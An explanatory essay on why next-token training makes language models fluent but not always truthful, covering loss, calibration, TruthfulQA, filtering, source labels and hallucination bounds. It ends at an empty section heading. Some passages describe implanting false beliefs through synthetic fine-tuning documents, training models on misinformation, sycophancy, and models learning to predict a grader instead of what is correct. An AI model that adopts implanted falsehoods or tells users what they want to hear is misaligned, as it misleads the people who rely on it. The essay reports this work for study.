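# Fluency and truth in language models: why next-token training separates them and which training objectives bring them together

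## What next-token training rewards

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers first train them on a very large collection of human writing. Their output is almost always grammatical and on topic, but it may be false. A model that explains a point of law correctly may invent a court case to go with it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that included made-up cases. Developers have tried to reduce such errors by filtering the training text, fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding models for answering "I don't know", giving them documents to answer from, and having them debate each other. To judge any of these remedies, one has to know what problem it is meant to correct,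 starting with the objective of the first stage of training.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout the whole collection of text, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numerical weights inside the network) to reduce the prediction error. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training covers all later training, on example answers, human rankings of answers or graded tasks, so that the model responds to requests. Pretraining took nearly all the computation behind InstructGPT,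 OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its starting model, GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain, and the two main steps of post-training together took about 65.

### The next-token loss

The prediction error that pretraining reduces is the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the model pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.61. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.) For a text of n tokens, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the loss of a model q as the expected value, over texts from the training source, of

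−(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token number i after the tokens before it. Every term in the formula concerns what somebody wrote. None concerns whether it was so.

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training text, followed by "Canberra" 70 times and by "Sydney" 30 times. The table shows the average loss of four possible models on the next token, counting each answer as a single token, and how often each model would answer falsely if it sampled from its own probabilities.

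| Canberra | Sydney | "I don't know" | Average loss (nats) | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.61 | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 35% | 15% | 50% | 1.30 | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.39 | 1% |

Suppose that in 100 texts, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 70 times and "Sydney" 30 times. A model that gives Canberra probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest when q matches the text's frequency of 0.7. A model that gives Canberra 99% is right far more often, but its loss is more than twice as high, and higher even than that of a model that gives each city 50%. Compared with the 70% model, its loss is about 0.35 nats lower on each Canberra but 3.4 nats higher on each Sydney, because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability nears zero. Declining to answer also has a high loss, because people rarely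 follow "The capital of Australia is" with "I don't know".

Real text makes this error less likely than the example suggests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the right answer appears so often. A real model also has more than five words of context, and an encyclopedic opening will raise the probability of Canberra. A developer can also have the system always choose the most likely token, which yields Canberra every time in the example, but this works only where most of the text is right.

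Kalai and Vempala make the same point for training text that contains no falsehoods. Their example is a sentence reporting that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a system that generates such sentences unprompted will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened. Both uses rely on the same probabilities, which pretraining optimises for predicting the next word, as the keyboard does.

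### Why fluency comes easily and truth does not

Grammar recurs in every sentence, whatever the subject, so all text provides training in it. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, review small models that learn much of syntax from under 10 million words, though such models generally stay below human level on the tests. Current large models train on trillions of words, but individual facts appear in them far less often than grammatical patterns do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the two cases to sorting photographs of pets. With enough examples, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to identify a pet's birthday. Pretraining text also consists only of examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

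Cao and Vempala have proved a stronger result about fluency. If a checker of limited size can distinguish k-token stretches of the model's writing from the training text with advantage a, its outputs can be used to reweight the model's probabilities and lower the loss by at least a²/4k per token. So once a slightly larger model can no longer lower the loss by much, such a checker can barely distinguish the model's writing from the training text. The proof is for recurrent networks, an older design than today's transformers, and it assumes that training reaches the minimum, but it explains well why long passages are coherent. It also suggests where next-token training will produce truth as well as fluency. A small program can detect a missing bracket or a faulty step in arithmetic, so if the training text gets these right, the model must as well. A program that checks birthdays has to contain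 the birthdays, and the model size that the theorem requires grows with the size of the checker.

Measurements during pretraining fit this picture. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian models tested throughout training on 100 grammar probes and on factual questions where guessing scores 25%. Performance on the two developed quite differently. On the factual questions, a model of 160 million parameters reached 34–38% fairly early and stayed in that range despite further training, ending at 35.9%. A tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 19.6 percentage points. These results suggest that more training text alone won't fill in the facts, though they come from one model family in one language.

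Because the loss does not measure meaning, it can also penalise a harmless change of wording as much as a change from truth to falsehood. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that if the text has "mother" where the model favoured "mom", the loss treats the prediction as an error.

Pretraining does teach some truth. Most factual statements in ordinary writing are roughly right, and a model that has absorbed them predicts the next ones better. GPT-3, with no documents to consult and no examples in its prompt, answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, according to Türkoğlu. Next-token training also puts some pressure on a model to keep track of whether statements are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear together.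 For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. In a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both marked certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. These labels mostly mark events that an article reports as not having happened, so they are a loose stand-in for false claims. The researchers then trained very small transformers on artificial text in which true statements appeared with true ones and random statements with random ones. The networks first memorised the individual facts and later, more slowly, learned to separate true contexts from false ones, because that lowered the loss.

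That result is only partly reassuring, because the model learns truth only as far as it helps to predict text. "True" in the experiment means the answer that is frequent in the training data, which is Canberra in the Australian example but could have been something else. A model that detects a false context also uses that information to predict what comes next, so it becomes less sure of the right answer.

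### Truthfulness, honesty and two kinds of calibration

A model is truthful when what it states is true, and honest when it states what it believes to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", its answer is honest but false. The same model would be truthful but dishonest if it answered "Canberra" because the user seems to want that.

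Applying the distinction requires a way to find out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into a model's beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, addresses this problem by attributing a belief to a model only if the model holds it consistently.

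A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked three leading chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly, giving a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme. Each could have abstained, for instance by replying "I don't know." When models can abstain, the error rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions asked) is no longer simply 100% minus accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports 24% right and 75% wrong for its o4-mini model, which almost never abstained, and 22% right and 26% wrong for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half. Accuracy alone favors o4-mini, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

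"Calibration" can describe how well a model matches its training text or how well its confidence matches the facts. In Kalai and Vempala's definition, a model's generation is calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability occur, on average, about that often in the source of the training text. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. Suppose that for every country, as for Australia, the training text gave the true capital 70% of the time and a bigger city the other 30%. A model that copied those frequencies would have perfectly calibrated generation. But its confidence would be badly calibrated, because it would assign 70% confidence to its most probable answer each time, and that answer would always be right.

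In practice, base models do better than this example suggests. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models giving short answers were reliably close to calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned in writing first were not. The proposed explanation is that pretraining tends to correct miscalibration when doing so is an easy way to reduce the loss. If a model were 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60%, for example, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss. This argument requires the training text to agree with the answer key, which it does not in the invented world of capitals. Confidence measured by repeated sampling also doesn't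 establish what a model will tell a user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes token probabilities, confidence put into words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing, and notes that a model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another.

### Four causes and three questions

False answers have four main sources:

- The training text is wrong, and the model repeats what people often write (an imitative falsehood).
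- The training text hardly covers the fact, and the model fills the gap with something of the right form, which Kalai and colleagues prove will happen even if the text is free of errors.
- The model holds the right answer but does not give it.
- Later training rewards guessing, because most tests give no credit for abstaining, or rewards pleasing, as when a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief (*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses the usual name for this, sycophancy).

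A single wrong answer rarely shows which of these causes produced it. GPT-3's score on TriviaQA rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The model's weights were the same and it had no documents to consult, so it could already have answered some of the questions it had missed, even though those errors would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

It helps to judge any remedy by asking what the best-scoring model under its objective would say. If that ideal model produces falsehoods, more data and better optimisation move the trained model towards producing them too. Under the next-token loss, for example, the ideal model answers "Sydney" 30 times in 100 when asked for the capital of Australia. If the ideal model is truthful, the remaining problem is how close training gets to it.

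The gain may not hold on subjects the model was not trained on. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict instead of recognising correct code. These would lead to different judgments on code whose faults the engineer would miss. The paper proves that if a training method does not favour any one of several equally capable models, perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee the honest one, which recognises correct code. The theorem does not estimate how often training produces a model that predicts the engineer's verdict instead, which is an empirical question.

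Türkoğlu reports an early test of retrieval, in which a system fetches documents for the model to answer from. With a 2016 index of Wikipedia, the system correctly named 70% of the world leaders of 2016 but only 4% of those of 2018. Its accuracy depended on the index, so the gain would not last without it. For many uses that is acceptable, since someone can update the index without retraining the model.

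The causes matter because a remedy can remove one and only hide another. Suppose a developer trains a model to abstain whenever its confidence is below 75%. The error rate falls, and the model may have stopped guessing, but it still lacks the facts that its training text hardly covered. It now abstains when asked about them. The rule does harm in the Australian example, where a model that is 70% sure of Canberra withholds a correct answer. And if 95 writers in 100 repeat the same mistake, the model is 95% sure of it and still states it under the rule.

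## Falsehoods learned from the training text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes imitative falsehoods, which a model repeats because people often write them, from errors that a model makes because it has learned its training text badly. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, which is about a tenth of the right figure. Hardly anyone has written that answer, so a model with a lower next-token loss should make the mistake less often. The same model may repeat imitative falsehoods more often.

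### The TruthfulQA test

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model first. They graded answers by literal truth, so a superstition counted as false however many people believed it, and "No comment" counted as true. Since a model could score 100% by declining every question, they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

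A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, reached 58%. Of its answers, 21% were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

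Because the researchers had picked questions that GPT-3 answered incorrectly, larger models might have scored worse because of odd wording. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these matched controls. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little, and another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, also scored worse with size, although nobody had chosen the questions to make those models fail. This is good evidence that the larger models were reproducing misconceptions. Developers can still use this method. If a model fails a question about a misconception but passes its matched control, the form of the question probably did not cause the failure.

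Larger models no longer score worse on TruthfulQA, and scores now seem to rise with size even among base models. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the test's creators judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, to be probably close to human level on a new two-choice version. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training probably accounts for much of the improvement.

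A high score has also become harder to interpret. Developers may have targeted these questions, or similar ones, in post-training, and scores now tend to rise with general ability. The answers also contain clues. In the older multiple-choice version, several wrong options often paraphrase one another, so a model can beat chance by picking the odd one out. The creators doubt that models relied on this, because nearly all of them scored higher with two choices, where there is no odd one out. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of the test, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, so a model that has learned to start with "No" would look more truthful than it is.

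### When prediction favours the right answer

Web text often contains both right and wrong answers to the same question. A model that perfectly minimised the next-token loss would reproduce their proportions, but a model trained in practice might give the right answer more often, for example if right answers are easier to learn. To test this, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

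One of the problems is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends at 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as ending at 2x + 11. In another, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed the same false rule. A rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket, for example, gives 6x + 5 and then 2x + 5. In both versions, right and wrong solutions were equally common and written in the same style.

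The usual way to measure a preference is to compare the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This overstates the preference when the error can take many forms. Suppose there are 12 possible wrong answers. A model that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong gives the right answer 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The right answer wins every comparison, although the model still gives wrong answers half the time. Krestnikov instead divided the probability of the right answer by the total for the right answer and every wrong answer that the error generator could produce:

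share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that matches the training frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many wrong answers there are. The table shows the right answer's share under both methods.

| Parameters | Random errors, all possible errors counted | Random errors, only the one in the text counted | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
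| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the largest of these models favoured the right answer by 9 points. The advantage would have been 27.6 points if only the error in the text were counted. By another common measure, the right answer beat that one error 87.4% of the time. The smaller models give some probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares do not show a preference for falsehood. A 3.5-million-parameter model did this even when Krestnikov trained it on a related set of problems with no errors.

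At every model size, correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed one false rule. The models gave the correct solution a higher probability in slightly under 50% of pairs, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern on new problems, favoring the correct solution in 54.5–56.8% of pairs against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against one false rule. The result was similar in ordinary prose. When names in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs were replaced consistently, such as every "France" with "Japan", models gave a higher probability to the true paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs.

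Krestnikov first suspected that models favor right answers because one correct rule takes less room to store than many unrelated errors. Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but the effect disappeared once all the possible wrong answers were counted. For example, adding a second false rule raised the right answer's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, while its share stayed at about 48%. Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. When a digit visible in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the right answer's share fell to 43–45% in the larger models. It was still more probable than that particular wrong answer, so the models' arithmetic predictions may simply have become less certain. One exception to the main result remains unexplained. A false rule that added a constant to the first multiplication, but left the rest of the working correct,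 lost to the right answer, which had a 55.6% share at 86 million parameters.

These models are small and trained on formal mathematics, so the results may not carry over to a commercial model. They do suggest that popular misconceptions are more worrying than scattered slips and typos, which partly cancel out. A popular misconception resembles the single false rule because everyone who repeats it gives the same wrong answer.

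### Inferring who is writing

Unlike Krestnikov's problems, which came with no hint of who had solved them, real text is full of hints about who wrote it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models use these hints to tell truth from falsehood. They hypothesised that writers who tend to be right share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise this group, which the researchers call a truthful persona, can predict what its members would write about a new subject.

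They tested the idea with invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 (addition) and incorrectly give 1 (subtraction). Each equation began with a label identifying its author. In one training set, some authors were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every operator. In the other set, each of these authors was right about some operators and wrong about the rest. The model then had to complete equations by other authors, using the one operator of the four that it had not seen them use. With the first training set, it gave the right answer for an author who had been truthful so far and the wrong one for an untruthful author. With the second, it tended to give the wrong answer even for the most truthful author.

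Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much the next-token loss rewards this kind of inference in their artificial text, where two statements are either both true or both random. If there are many possible answers, a model that knows which kind of text it has before it saves an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

on the second statement, where ρ is the share of true texts. That is 0.69 nats if half the texts are true, but only about 0.06 if 99% are. So the pressure to separate truthful from untruthful authors is weakest where nearly everything is true.

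The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the internal activations of Alpaca, a small chat model, as it processed a TruthfulQA question, whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier did better than chance, but not by much. They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% with an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% with human graders. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help.

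This looks like a model switching to a truthful persona, but it could also be a model learning to say "No", since Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often correct. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59% after fine-tuning on true answers, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers cut truthfulness on the same questions to 31%, so the evidence that untruthfulness carried over to new questions is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness did.

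Even if the hypothesis is right, a base model will still continue a conspiracy theorist's text with similar claims. And if careful authors share a misconception, the truthful persona will include it too. The hypothesis does give developers a reason to expect that better information about authorship would help.

### Filtering the text

The most direct remedy is to leave false text out, but the filters that developers commonly apply to web pages were built for other purposes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested five of them, which select pages that are in English, don't repeat themselves, or resemble good writing. None of the five checks facts, including the strictest, which kept 2.1% of the text.

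On a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, small models reached a lower loss when trained on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did best with no filter. Adding pages with their words in random order usually improved the 330-million-parameter model. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter could overtake training with a standard set of filters at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly three million times what GPT-3's pretraining took, so quality filters still help for now. But these experiments measured next-token loss on cleaner text, and a model can improve on that while learning misconceptions from pages that a filter would have removed. The researchers acknowledge that false content that looks like good writing could do harm, though they did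 not find much of it in Common Crawl.

A developer can also filter out particular content, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did with hazardous biology. A list of forbidden terms removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase. Rechecking the flagged documents with a classifier reduced the final-phase figure to 4.96%. This approach suits hazardous biology because the subject has its own vocabulary. A false page about vaccines uses much the same words as a true one, so a filter for falsehood would have to assess the claims, and would let through any false claim that its assessor wrongly judged to be true.

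An imperfect filter may still help if it changes which answer is in the majority. When solutions following one consistent false rule made up 80% of the total, Krestnikov's models preferred the false answer in 90% of comparisons. This fell to 72% when those solutions made up 60%, and to about half when they made up half. Developers can also shift the balance by repeating true statements about selected facts. But if a filter removes the pages that discuss a misconception, including those that correct it, the model may lack the facts to answer and guess instead. A developer who checks only whether the old misconception is gone will not notice this.

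### Labelling sources

A developer can label each document with its source instead of removing doubtful text. Suppose that 50 of the 100 texts about Australia's capital come from atlases, and all of them give Canberra. The other 50 are forum posts, of which 20 give Canberra and 30 give Sydney. Without labels, the ideal model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time. With a label at the start of each text, it answers "Canberra" every time after an atlas label and 40% of the time after a forum label. The developer can then put the atlas label in front of users' questions.

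Most experiments with labels have measured how fast models learn. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model whose training documents began with their web addresses did as well on standard tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained quality scores did speed up learning, but combining them with addresses brought no further gain. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), random strings work as well as real addresses, provided that documents from the same site get the same string. So the benefit seems to come from grouping documents, as one would expect from the persona hypothesis, and the label need not indicate reliability. However, faster learning does not necessarily mean fewer falsehoods, and a model could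 use the groups to imitate bad sources more exactly.

Some direct evidence suggests that models can learn to rely on a label. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned models on text in which a random tag marked useful documents. In later fine-tuning, the models made more use of new text that carried the tag, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. Outside the laboratory, this could lead models to learn falsehoods, since a misleading website can copy the look of a reliable one.

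Current models seem to have learned little of this skill from ordinary training. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) showed models claims from named sources and measured how far they changed their answers. The changes had almost no correlation with a source's reliability (0.03) and slightly more with its popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were better at accepting true claims but no better at favouring reliable sources. When models rated each source first, the changes correlated fairly well with their own ratings (0.46) but hardly at all with actual reliability (0.09). The main problem therefore seems to be that models misjudge which sources are reliable. This is a tentative reason to label training text with an independent assessment of its source as well as the source's name.

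### Marking claims as false

A developer might also keep a false document and add a warning to it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to implant false facts in models. For each of 24 false facts, they generated documents that treated it as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, on 40,000 such documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages, using the same loss as in pretraining. The model came to assert most of the facts, defend them in debate and use them in practical tasks. After training on documents that gave 450 °F as the usual temperature for baking cakes (it is about 350 °F), it could repeat the error in code for a smart oven.

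The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily identified the warning and classified the content as false.

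The next-token loss may explain this. Each document states the false claim after a warning, so the model lowers its loss by making that claim more probable. It could do this only after a warning, as the developer wants, or everywhere. Since the training mix contains few if any documents on the same subject without a warning, the two solutions have nearly the same loss, and the objective doesn't favour the first.

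Slocum and colleagues did find one variation that worked. They replaced the documents with chats that began by stating a set of false facts and instructing the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer asserted the facts. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents gave only partial protection. The researchers suggest that the model associated the falsehoods with a role it was playing. This fits the persona hypothesis, but a plain warning is not enough to make a model attribute the text to someone else.

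The experiment concentrated tens of thousands of documents on one claim, which is more than pretraining would, and belief typically appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 of them. A few falsehoods marked as false among many accurate pages may do little damage, but developers should not count on warnings to neutralise false text.

Direct questions are a poor way to find out whether false training text has damaged a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched true ones. Asked directly, the misinformed models chose the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game where they had to pick a card using their knowledge of capital cities, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Training on false documents could also shift a model's decisions towards the false answer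 on facts it still got right when asked directly.

A second experiment used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped repeating the posts' inflated number of arrests but still stated that people had been arrested for arson. The misleading wording led to this claim even when the training documents kept the number at 24. A test of the number alone would have missed this problem, so tests of a changed training text should include tasks that depend on the fact without requiring the model to state it, such as the oven code.

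### What the remedies leave in place

Filtering, source labels and warnings all keep the next-token loss, so the ideal model still imitates its training text. After filtering, it gives each remaining answer as often as that answer appears in the filtered text. With source labels, it answers as the named source would, which is truthful only if the source is right. With warnings, the best-scoring model confines the falsehood to marked documents if the unmarked ones state the truth. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the unmarked documents mostly didn't mention the subject, and the falsehood spread beyond the marked documents.

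These remedies also differ in how well they carry over to new subjects. A filter corrects only the claims it catches. Labels could do more, because a source that is careful about geography is probably careful about history too, and the invented arithmetic shows a model making that kind of inference. The inference worked there because the truthful authors were right about nearly everything. A model could infer much less from the label on a news site with good political reporting and a bad health column. A developer can measure the carry-over by testing the model on misconceptions that weren't used to design the labels, along with matched controls.

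Filtering the training text requires no extra step once the model is in use, although later training on unfiltered text can bring the falsehoods back. With source labels, either the system must add a trusted label to each question or post-training must teach the model to answer as a trusted source by default, because users' questions come without labels. If the trusted sources are mistaken, the correction has to come from outside the training text.

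## False answers about facts the text barely covers

A model would still make false statements if a developer removed every falsehood from its training text, because the text barely covers some facts. Writers often mention Einstein's birthday, for example, but many people's birthdays appear only in an obituary, or nowhere. For a 2025 OpenAI preprint, an earlier version of the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, the researchers asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

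The next-token loss favours guesses like these. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, each date is one token, and writers always complete a sentence about the person's birthday with a date. A model with no information about the birthday then does best by giving all 365 dates the same probability, for an average loss of 5.9 nats. A model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has an average loss of 10.5 nats. The first model has the lower loss, but it outputs a false birthday 364 times in 365.

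A model that exactly matched an error-free body of writing would produce no false statements. But the training text is a finite sample of that writing and leaves some facts out, and the model still has to assign probabilities to statements about those facts.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, because no rule can derive them from other facts. The inequality 572 < 120523 is systematic, since a model that has learned to compare numbers can judge it without having seen it. There is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how much the training text leaves out, and nobody can count the omissions directly.

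Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation is of something new, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of observations so far whose subject appears only once. For example, a text might contain ten birthday statements: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three obscure people. The singleton rate is 3 in 10, so about 30% of further birthday statements from the same source should concern someone new. This works because if we remove each of the ten statements in turn, in three cases the person isn't mentioned in the other nine, so the removed statement would have been new to someone who had read only those nine. If the statements are independent samples, the next one is about as likely to be new.

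The estimate is rough with only ten statements, but with a million it has a 99% probability of being within 0.6 percentage points of the true figure, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof.

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove a lower bound on hallucination. They assumed that each document contains at most one fact, that every statement in the text is true, that there are far more possible falsehoods than facts, and that all statements missing from the text are equally likely to be true. For a model trained on n documents and writing without a prompt, they showed that with at least 99% probability

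hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where the hallucination rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and miscalibration is its distance from calibrated generation. The last two terms are tiny for large texts about subjects with many possible falsehoods. If half of all posts about who ate what, and where, appear exactly once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunches it describes.

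### From judging statements to generating them

The 2026 paper extends the result to questions and to models that may abstain. It does so by comparing two tasks, generating statements and judging whether they are valid. In the judging task, half of the statements come from the source of the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

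error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ compares how much of the model's output, and how much of the source's text, consists of statements that the model rates above the threshold. If these make up 80% of the output and 60% of the text, δ is 0.2.

The missing birthday can be used to test the theorem. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. If a model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the threshold and is classified as false, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the judging task, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the actual error rate of 364/365.

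A model that always answers "I don't know" also rejects the true date and so misclassifies 50%. But its entire output is above the threshold, and none of the source's text is, because the source always gives the date. That makes δ equal to 1, and the bound drops below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining, but only if it is not calibrated.

The proof handles statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the model's only misclassifications are errors it accepts as valid. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

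Below the threshold, the model's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the source's text, and so 15% of the judging task. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, since at most |V| valid statements fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the 15%. If δ is not zero, the output below the threshold may be smaller by up to δ, so the theorem subtracts δ.

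### Why training keeps the model calibrated

The bound would mean little if training left δ large. Kalai and colleagues show that it normally does not, by considering one simple adjustment to the model. Take the model whose high-probability statements make up 80% of its output but only 60% of the text. Multiply the probabilities of all those statements by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss per text becomes

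L(s) = L(1) − 0.6 log s + log(0.8s + 0.2)

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is δ. When the slope isn't zero, a small adjustment to s can lower the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 0.375, which brings the model's share down to 60% and cuts the loss by about 0.10 nats. The same calculation works for any shares, so a model at a minimum of the next-token loss has a δ of zero, as long as its parameters are flexible enough to make this adjustment.

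A small δ is a weak requirement. Even mediocre training should achieve it, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would meet it without having learned anything. A developer can measure δ by sampling training text and the model's own output, then comparing the share of each that is above the threshold.

### The size of the bound for birthdays

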